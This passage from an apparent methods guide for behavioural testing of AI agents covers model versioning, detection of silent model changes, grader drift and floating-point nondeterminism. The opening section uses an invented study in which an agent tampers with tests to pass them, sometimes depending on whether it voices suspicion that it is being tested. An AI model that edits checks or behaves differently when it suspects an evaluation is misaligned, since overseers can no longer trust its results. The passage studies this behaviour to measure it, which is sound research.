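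If ten of the suspicious runs were on those tasks, the agent tampered in two of those ten (20%) and in 38 of the other 40 (95%). This would be much better evidence that suspicion and restraint go together, but it still wouldn't show that suspicion caused the restraint. Tampering could instead prevent suspicion, because an agent that edits the tests early may finish before it has seen enough of the sandbox to become suspicious.

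Dropping the suspicious runs would raise the overall rate from 8% to 9.5% in both cases. In the first case, most of the rise comes from the changed mix of tasks. The ten tasks make up 47 of the remaining 400 runs, compared with 50 of the original 500, and restoring their one-tenth share lowers the rate to 8.1%. In the second case, they make up 40 of the remaining 400, so their share is unchanged and the rate stays at 9.5%. The team therefore reports 8% for all runs, the two separate rates, and the counts for each task.

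To test whether cues that suggest a test affect tampering, the team can prepare two versions of the sandbox, one with realistic names and history and one with obvious placeholders, and keep the faulty code and instructions identical. It randomly assigns new runs of every task to the two versions, then compares tampering across all the runs in each, whether or not the agent voices suspicion, because sorting the runs by suspicion would undo the random assignment. A difference beyond chance would show that the cues affect tampering. If the placeholders made the agent voice suspicion far more often but the tampering rate stayed the same, the team would have good reason to think that this kind of suspicion matters little in its study.

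## Choosing a model and fixing its version

A team that randomly assigns runs to two versions of a sandbox assumes that the same model answers in both. Repeating the study a year later also assumes that the original model is still available. With a rented model, the main evidence for either assumption is the model name in the request, and some names come with much stronger guarantees than others.

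### What a model name refers to

Some model names are aliases, which the provider may point to a newer version. Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so a study that used this name from February to June tested two models. Other names, such as OpenAI's `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, refer to a snapshot, a version that the provider says it will keep fixed.

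A model name without a date can refer to either a snapshot or an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the newest dated version of an earlier model. Anthropic dropped the dates from its snapshot names with the 4.6 generation.

Even a snapshot fixes only part of the system that produces a response. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights constant but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks each token. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour and are the most likely explanation when a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

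Changing the system prompt, the instructions that a provider or developer puts before the user's text, can greatly affect a model's behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached the version of xAI's Grok that answers users on X. xAI blamed two of them on employees and one on a bad update. Changes to the model itself can be just as hard for users to identify. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o unusually agreeable in ChatGPT. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model shortly before could not tell whether their findings still applied.

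Downloading an open-weight model avoids most of these problems, because the team can compute a digest of the weight files, keep a copy and choose the hardware, software and settings used to run them. Many teams instead pay a company to run the open weights, and that company may store them at a lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers.

| The name refers to | Weights | Precision and serving software | System prompt and filters | Routing |
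|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alias | The provider may replace them | The provider may change them | The provider may change them | The provider may send requests to a newer model |
| A snapshot | The provider promises to keep them fixed | The provider may change them | The provider may change them | Requests may go to different machines, and after retirement to a different model |
| Downloaded weights | The team keeps its own copy | The team chooses them | The team chooses them | The team uses its own machines |
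| Open weights served by a company | The company may serve an altered copy | The company chooses them | The company may add its own | A gateway that resells several services may switch between companies |

A chat application is a poor substitute for any of these in a behavioural test because it may add a hidden system prompt, web search and memories of earlier conversations, all of which its provider can change without notice. The invented team sends its requests directly to an endpoint.

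### How long a version lasts

Providers retire snapshots as well as aliases, with notice ranging from weeks to months. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but it may withdraw a preview model after about two weeks. GPT-5 got six months' notice, but other generally available models have had less. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027.

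Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and recent notice periods have been close to that minimum. On 30 September 2026 the company announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on 30 November. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some Claude models on their cloud services, so a model may be available there for a longer or shorter time.

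Google's plans for retiring models can change quickly. On 18 September 2026 Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November and stopped serving them under their own names on 1 December.

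For a researcher, what happens to requests after a model is retired matters more than how much notice the provider gives. Anthropic's endpoint returns an error, while Google's now often answers with a different model. As recently as December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined a shutdown as turning the endpoint off completely. But in October 2026 Google began sending requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, which it had released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, and Releasebot lists a similar switch from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December. Google's separate cloud platform seems to work differently, since its migration guide tells customers how to resolve the errors that retirements cause.

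Redirection keeps a commercial product working, but it can corrupt a study without anyone noticing. Suppose the invented team completes 250 runs the day before such a switch and 250 the day after. If the old model tampers in 8% of runs and the new one in 2%, the team records 25 cases in 500 runs and reports a rate of 5%, which is neither model's rate. To guard against this, the team can check the retirement schedule before it starts and, if the provider returns a model name in its responses, stop the study when that name changes.

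The schedules also help a team choose a model, since Anthropic lists an earliest retirement date for each active one. A team starting a year-long project in December 2026 would be safer with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 5.5 will stay available until at least 22 September 2027, while the earliest retirement date for Haiku 4.5 passed in October.

A model can also remain available after a setting that a study used has been removed. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, so requests that include it fail. Google deprecated the same setting in July.

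### Which claims a closed model can support

A model that nobody outside its provider can inspect or keep is a questionable subject for research. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that how serious the problem is depends on the kind of claim researchers make. They call a model closed if users can only send it text and read its replies.

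The easiest claim to support is that a behaviour occurred at least once, for example that the agent edited the tests. A closed model is acceptable for this, because the saved transcript still supports the claim after the provider withdraws the model. A closed model is also acceptable for producing something that others can check themselves, such as a mathematical proof.

The rate an evaluation reports, such as 8%, should roughly hold if someone runs the same agent again. But researchers may not be able to run the same model version, which Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning problem. To solve it, a provider would have to let researchers select an exact version, keep that version available for a reasonable period, and give them grounds to trust both promises. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all three. Anthropic's snapshots partly meet the first condition, but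 the company can still change the software around the weights.

Comparing two models also raises what Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. If one agent tampers more than another, the cause may be the model, a hidden system prompt, a filter or the method of picking tokens. With fixed versions, researchers could still compare the two systems as complete products, but they could not explain the difference. Researchers cannot study what happens inside a model without its weights, which they need to see its activations, and they sometimes need its training data too.

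Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers should use an open-weight model whenever they can, and that reviewers may reject a paper that uses a closed model without addressing these problems. They don't accept better reported performance as a sufficient reason to choose a closed model, because the evidence for that performance has the same weaknesses.

This seems right for research on how language models work, but too strict for much safety testing. Hundreds of millions of people use closed systems, and tests on an open-weight model can't establish how those systems behave. Users interact with the whole product, including its filters and system prompt, so a safety test doesn't need to separate these from the model. The result may stop being useful when the provider withdraws the model, but people also decide whether to rely on a model while it is in use. Michaelov and colleagues themselves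 accept closed models in research on harmful outputs and on how AI systems affect people.

Even with open weights, the test tasks may have been in the training data, which most developers don't publish. The developer may also replace or remove the files, so Michaelov and colleagues advise recording the source and date of the download, and keeping a copy if the licence allows it.

The invented team can measure tampering in the closed model it wants to study, then run the same tasks with a downloaded model as a control. If a second team later gets the same rate with the downloaded model but a different rate with the closed one, the tasks, scaffold and grader are probably working as before. The most likely cause of the difference is then the closed model or the way its provider serves it.

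### Changed behaviour and lost ability

In 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to how models change between versions. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. On one task, deciding whether a number is prime, accuracy varied by up to 60% between versions, according to Michaelov and colleagues. Many readers took the paper's results as evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse.

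Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. The first version of the study asked only about prime numbers. On that test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero, although neither can tell primes from other numbers. A switch from one answer to the other therefore looks like a collapse in mathematical skill. Adding numbers that are not prime would show that both models give the same answer every time.

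The warning about reproducibility still holds despite the objection, since a second team would have obtained a different score whatever the reason. But the study compared versions that OpenAI had openly released as different, so it is not evidence that a snapshot changes while its name stays the same. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the GPT-3.5 part, because the company has withdrawn both versions.

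### Log probability tracking

Developers who call a model by a fixed name often suspect that it has changed but cannot confirm it. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a post on Google's forum, a developer asked whether the company had swapped the model, because scores for similar audio clips had become less consistent under settings used since April. Differences between the clips, or chance, could explain this, so the complaint is not evidence that Google changed anything.

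Rerunning a large test every day would detect many changes, but it is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper method that uses logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. Some endpoints return these for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A logprob carries more information than the chosen token, because a token's probability can fall from 50% to 45% without changing which token the model picks.

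Logprobs vary slightly between identical requests for numerical reasons, so a single pair of readings can't show that a model has changed. Log probability tracking compares averages instead:

1. The researchers send a very short prompt, the letter "x", and request one token of output with its list of logprobs. They repeat this, for example ten times, and later collect a second sample in the same way.
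2. For every token that appears in any of the lists, they calculate its average logprob in each sample. If a list lacks the token, they fill the gap with the lowest logprob in that list, because the missing value can't be higher.
3. They take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average these differences over all the tokens. For *n* tokens with averages *a* in the first sample and *b* in the second, the result is *S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|) / *n*.
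4. They use a permutation test to estimate how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance.

Suppose only two tokens appear. In the first sample their average logprobs are −0.70 and −1.20, which correspond to probabilities of about 50% and 30%. In the second sample they are −0.78 and −1.10, or about 46% and 33%. The absolute differences are 0.08 and 0.10, so *S* is 0.09. Without the absolute values, the rise in one token's logprob would largely cancel the fall in the other's.

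Whether 0.09 is a large difference depends on how much the endpoint normally fluctuates. For the permutation test, the researchers pool the 20 responses, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups of ten and recalculate *S*. If the model has not changed, the real split by date should look like a random split. If 8 of 1,000 random splits give 0.09 or more, the p-value is 0.008, which is good evidence of a change, whereas 300 such splits would give a p-value of 0.3 and very little evidence.

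Chauvin and colleagues tested how small a change log probability tracking can detect, using 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters. They trained some briefly on extra conversations, removed part of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They measured AUC, here the probability that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 and could detect a single step of additional training. It was much weaker when the extra training used LoRA, which adjusts a model through a small set of added parameters and changes it far less.

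### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. At the usual 5% threshold, the permutation test would have produced about 227 false alarms a day, so they used a stricter rule. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

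This rule catches only large shifts. When *S* is 1.0, a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The 0.09 in the example would have gone unreported, however small its p-value.

Even so, the monitoring found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints and at seven of the ten providers. Open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability, accounted for 34 of them. The count alone exaggerates the contrast because most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but a difference remains after accounting for the length of monitoring. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three suspected changes between them, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year, while the other seven providers had 34, or about 1.1.

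Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, but found one in GPT-4o as served by Azure. A team that tests a model through one company should therefore not assume that its result holds for the same model served by another.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 changes the rule flagged were real, or how many others it missed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

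The method works only where the endpoint returns logprobs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. The method can also miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes long answers shorter. Providers can obstruct it, even unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, although one-token requests still worked on its own service.

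### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2025) offers a method that needs only text. Researchers collect many answers to the same prompts from two endpoints, or from one endpoint at two times. They measure how much two answers differ by counting the positions at which the texts don't match. If answers are more alike within each source than between sources, the two sources probably behave differently.

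Chauvin and colleagues compared model equality testing with their own method, log probability tracking, on the 290 altered models. Model equality testing, using 25 prompts and answers of 50 tokens, had an AUC of 0.67. Running it hourly would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $0.14 for log probability tracking. They also tried comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions. This had an overall AUC of 0.878, close to that of log probability tracking, but was much less sensitive to small changes. When they removed weights from a model, the share removed had to be at least 64 times as large as with log probability tracking before the accuracy comparison detected it reliably. Running this comparison hourly would cost $332 a year.

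The test favoured small changes and came from the winning method's developers. Model equality testing can still be the better choice, because it works on endpoints that don't return logprobs and can detect differences that appear only later in an answer. It also suits a single comparison, such as checking whether a company's version of an open-weight model behaves like the downloaded weights, because the cost of hourly monitoring is irrelevant there.

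### Verifying which system answered

A provider could label each answer with the system that produced it, so that outsiders don't have to work it out themselves. OpenAI's older interface has a field for this, `system_fingerprint`, and Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it identifies a stable system. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 readings from six model names, four of them dated snapshots, using the same prompt and settings every time. The readings for each name contained between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's readings.

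These results don't show that OpenAI kept changing the weights. OpenAI doesn't publicly explain exactly what the field covers, and requests probably reached many machines with slightly different configurations. Chauvin and colleagues found no large change at OpenAI, which is compatible with these results because configurations can differ without noticeably altering the answers. The results do mean that a researcher can't use the field to establish that two runs used the same system. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

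Ristea and Mavroudis propose two ways to let outsiders verify a model's identity. The stronger is attestation, in which the provider runs the model inside a protected part of the hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the weights and settings. Any change to these produces a different record, so a second team could check whether it had reached the original system without seeing the weights. But the provider has to take part and set the system up honestly, and the infrastructure for doing this at commercial scale doesn't yet exist.

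Outsiders can instead send a fixed set of test prompts and store the pattern of responses. Log probability tracking and model equality testing both work this way. This needs no cooperation from the provider, but it gives only a probability that the system is unchanged. A provider that recognised the prompts could also keep its answers to them constant while changing its other answers. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest publishing some prompts and keeping others secret. If only the answers to the secret prompts changed, the provider might have adapted to the public ones.

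For most research, the risk is that the provider changes the model during routine maintenance, not that it deceives researchers, so the less demanding approach is adequate. Attestation makes more sense when a regulator has approved a particular system and the provider has a reason to hide changes to it. With either approach, a second team can find out that the model has changed but can't recover the old version.

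### When the grader changes

An unchanged model can appear to improve because the program that scores it has changed. The standard example is Perspective API, a free online service that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers used it for years to compare language models, while its maintainers retrained it and warned that scores might change without notice.

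Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent old texts to the service again. In a widely used set of about 100,000 prompts, the number it rated toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023, a drop of 46%, though the paper gives 49%. The texts were identical, so the entire difference came from the service.

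The change also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had been running for only about six months and had scored 37 models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs, the share of toxic text changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

Researchers testing a new way of reducing toxicity often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers. Those scores came from an older grader that was generally stricter, so the comparison unfairly favoured the new method. One method's worst-case toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, although its outputs had not changed.

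Researchers who save the outputs can easily fix this problem by scoring old and new outputs together with one version of the grader. For benchmarks that add models over time, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set of texts that the maintainers rescore whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers rescore every earlier model too.

The same risk applies to any language model that grades transcripts. The invented team's main grader compares files and gives the same verdict every time, but its cheating scanner depends on a rented model. That scanner caught 38 of the 40 known tamperings. If the second team runs it on the same saved transcripts and it catches only 30, a change in the scanner, not the agent, explains the drop.

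A provider can also shut down tools it hosts. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation service, including the graders, and its feature for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. Teams that kept the only copy of a prompt or grading rule there had to move it before then.

### Before a model is retired

When a provider announces that it will retire a model, researchers have a last chance to collect data from it. With the invented team's eight containers, a full set of 500 runs takes about ten and a half hours, so even 60 days' notice leaves time for a second team to attempt a reproduction on the original model.

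The most useful extra experiment is to run the old model and its likely successor on the same tasks in the same week. Suppose the old model still tampers in 8% of runs and the successor in 3%. If a second team also measures 3% with the successor a year later, it can attribute the drop from the published 8% to the change of model. Without the overlapping runs, the drop could also have come from differences in the second team's scaffold, environment or grader.

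| What the team saves | What it allows after retirement |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts and the final files from every run | Others can regrade the runs, recalculate the rates and check individual cases |
| Every request exactly as sent, with all settings and the scaffold's code | Others can repeat the procedure with another model |
| The raw responses, with dates, the returned model name and any logprobs | Others can look for signs that the model changed during the study |
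| Overlapping runs with the successor | Later results with the successor can be linked to the old ones |
| Runs with a downloaded model, and a copy of its weights | Others can check the environment, scaffold and grader with a model that stays the same |

None of this lets anyone ask the retired model a new question. A team that needs to can check with the provider about exceptions. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity on a model after its shutdown date, and a partner's cloud service may keep a Claude model longer than Anthropic does.

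Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again but has given no date, so researchers can't plan replications around their return.

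## Why the same prompt gives different answers

A team that runs its own copy of a model can get two different answers from the same prompt and settings. Some of this variation comes from the serving software, which deliberately picks tokens at random. The rest is an unintended effect of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because changing a setting turns off the random picking but not the rounding effects.

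### Temperature

At each step, a model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / (exp(*z*₁ / *T*) + exp(*z*₂ / *T*) + … + exp(*z*ₙ / *T*))

Here exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and the sum covers all *n* tokens in the vocabulary. Dividing by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely.

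Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. At temperature 1, the first has a probability of 52.5% and the second 47.5%. At 0.7, the gap between the scores grows from 0.1 to 0.143, and the probabilities become 53.6% and 46.4%. At 0.1, the gap grows to 1 and the first token's probability rises to 73.1%. At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead, which is called greedy decoding. It picks the first token every time, even though the second is almost as likely at temperature 1.

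Temperature matters much less when one token scores far higher than the others. If two tokens score 6.0 and 2.0, the first token's probability is 98.2% at temperature 1 and 99.7% at 0.7.

Two other settings limit which tokens the software can pick. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*.

Researchers who use a model through a provider's API can't always request greedy decoding, because some providers are withdrawing the temperature setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, for example, reject any temperature, top-p or top-k value other than the default.

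### What a seed fixes

Serving software uses a generator that calculates random numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers. In the two-token example at temperature 1, the software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick the first token if the number is below 0.525.

The seed fixes the random number drawn, but not the probabilities. Suppose the number is 0.527, which is above the boundary between the first and second tokens, so the software picks the second. If rounding moves the boundary to 0.528 in another run, the software picks the first token instead. The two texts then differ, so the software applies later random numbers to different probabilities.

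A server that handles many requests together also has to keep each request's random numbers separate. If it assigns the numbers by place in the queue, a request that changes place gets different numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by attaching the random number generator's state to the request. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, accepts a separate seed for each request (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

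Google, OpenAI and Microsoft don't guarantee that a fixed seed will reproduce a response. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a fixed seed as a "best effort" to repeat the response. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says outputs will "mostly" be identical if the seed, the settings and the system fingerprint all match. Microsoft's *reproducible output* warns that responses often vary even then, and that longer ones generally vary more. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed parameter. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum points out that the company has deprecated it in one interface and left it out of a newer one.

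### Rounding and the order of additions

Greedy decoding needs no random numbers, so identical scores always lead to the same token. But the scores can change slightly between runs, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order in which they add.

Many models run in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Between 1 and 2, it can represent only values about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers, 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

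- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result, but extra precision doesn't always remove the difference. When Yuan and colleagues added 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders, the last bits of the result differed in both formats.

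The number of possible results grows quickly with the length of the sum. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but he got 102 different answers.

Rounding error depends on the number format. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Sindiramutty, 2026) measured the disturbance in six families of models when the number of requests computed together changed. The disturbance was 8 times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, another 16-bit format, and 8,192 times as large in float16 as in the 32-bit format. Bfloat16 uses 7 bits for a number's digits, float16 uses 10, and the 32-bit format uses 23. Each extra bit halves the rounding step, so three more bits make it 8 times smaller and another thirteen make it 8,192 times smaller again.

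### From server load to a different text

A server processes several requests together, as a batch, to use its graphics processors (GPUs) more efficiently. The programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU are called kernels (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). Many of them divide up a sum differently depending on the size of the batch.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a GPU with two processing units:

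1. When the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum so that neither unit is idle. One unit adds *a* and *b*, the other adds *c* and *d*, and the kernel combines the results as (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*).
2. When three other requests arrive with it, there is enough work for both units without splitting any sum. One unit adds all four numbers in turn, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*.

The order in which a server adds numbers can change the result, because each sum is rounded. In bfloat16, adding 0.003 to 1 and then adding another 0.003 gives 1, but adding the two 0.003s together first and then adding 1 gives 1.0078. The order can change with the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A researcher renting a model can't see or control the batch size.

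Most of these small shifts have no visible effect, because the highest-scoring token stays the same. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift can change which one ranks first. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy answers to the same question that diverge at such a point. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know".

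These probabilities imply that the two scores were about 0.125 apart in the first answer and almost equal in the second. A gap of 0.125 is one rounding step in bfloat16 for numbers between 16 and 32. Sindiramutty found the same median gap between competing scores where the chosen token changed, so the scores of 2.0 and 1.9 in the earlier example are close enough that the chosen token could change.

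Once one token changes, the model predicts every later token from a different text. Horace He asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The outputs included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, until the model gave Feynman's place of birth. At token 103, 992 outputs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The larger group then split repeatedly at later tokens where the leading candidates were nearly tied. This was one prompt and one model, so 80 may not be typical.

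He then replaced the usual kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. In the four-number example, such a kernel would always compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't switch to the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test, He requested 1,000 short answers from the smaller model Qwen3-8B on one GPU. They took 26 seconds with the usual kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones, or 42 seconds after he improved one of them. He had not tried hard to optimise the batch-invariant kernels.

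### How much the scores on a test change

Answers that are worded differently can still get the same test score. To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues gave four open-weight models the same problems, using greedy decoding, on twelve set-ups covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. Only two of the models wrote out long reasoning before answering. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition and MATH500 is a larger set of mathematics problems.

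| Model | AIME 2024, bfloat16 | AIME 2024, float16 | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, 9.15 points, should be read with some caution because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.33 points, so the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points. The number of problems probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since it alone would reduce the variation only to about 2.2 points. AIME problems are also harder, and the longer reasoning they require contains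 more near-ties where the outputs can diverge.

The 32-bit format removed the variation on AIME 2024 completely and left a little on other tests. It had a larger effect on the text of the answers. On MATH500, over 90% of the first model's answers differed between set-ups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. The length of its answers to each AIME problem also varied in bfloat16, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Variation that large could affect any test with a token limit.

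All four models had seven or eight billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues caution that much larger ones might behave differently.

A stable score can also hide changes in individual answers, as Verma found when prefix caching altered many texts but barely changed the average score. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing one token at a time. When they changed only the GPUs, one model's accuracy on a set of reasoning questions stayed at 73.5%, but pairs of set-ups disagreed on an average of 0.6% of the answers. Accuracy stayed the same because equal numbers of answers changed in each direction between right and wrong.

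It is less clear how much rounding matters when the temperature is above zero. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran questions in batches with other, randomly chosen questions and recorded the token probabilities. The probabilities shifted similarly in all four models, most for tokens with probabilities between 10% and 90% and much less near 0 or 100%. Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding will noticeably affect sampled text too. This is true of any one text generated with a fixed seed, but a rate measured over many runs should change much less, provided the shifts go in both directions.

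Yuan and colleagues also tried sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and found that the average score still varied between set-ups. In bfloat16, the largest standard deviation on AIME 2024 was 1.7 points. But each set-up's average came from only 480 draws, 16 for each of 30 problems, and chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's scores varied more in the 32-bit format than in bfloat16. The greedy results are therefore much better evidence of the effect of rounding.

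### Two explanations of the cause

Both 2025 studies trace the variation to rounding, but they disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues write that the order depends on how the GPU schedules its threads, the tasks it runs in parallel. If threads finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive, the same calculation could give a different answer each time.

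He quotes a passage from their paper and argues that this is not what happens. Some GPU programs do add results in order of arrival, but the ones that generate text with a language model don't need to. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, he got exactly the same result every time. On his account, a server that receives the same set of requests gives the same answers, and a user sees variation because other users' requests keep changing.

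The results of Yuan and colleagues also fit He's explanation. Their twelve scores each come from a different set-up, and changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU can change the order of additions without any race between threads. He's explanation is better supported, because fixing the order removed all the variation in his experiment.

The remedy differs between the two explanations. A 32-bit format makes the shifts so small that they rarely change a token, even on a different type of GPU, but it doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues reduce the memory by 34% with LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits before each calculation. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed. Batch-invariant kernels eliminate the shifts caused by batch size, but only on one type of hardware with one version of the software.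 They suit teams that can rent the same type of machine as the original researchers. Other teams will find 32-bit arithmetic more useful.

Sindiramutty tried a third remedy, training the model further so that its most likely token led the others by a wider margin. The share of answers that differed fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. This remedy doesn't help with behavioural testing, because the retrained model is no longer the one the researchers wanted to test.

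### What identical output still requires

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have a setting for deterministic output. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its version as a beta feature for recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and lists the models its developers have checked it on. This setting also works with a seed at a temperature above zero. LMSYS reports that SGLang's version slowed generation by 34% on average, and puts the slowdown in He's post at 61.5%.

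The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. Zhao and colleagues report that batch-invariant kernels reduce a server's token throughput by up to 74%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs deterministic output can cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch must then use the slower kernels.

Several newer systems try to avoid this cost:

- *LLM-42* generates text with the fast kernels, then checks it and goes back if it doesn't match the deterministic result.
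- Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, fills the batch with dummy entries so that it is always the same size while the model writes its answer. Most ordinary kernels then add in the same order every time. The system produced 15 to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods.
- *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size and shape of the batch and uses ordinary kernels, but it doesn't guarantee the same result for two different batch sizes.

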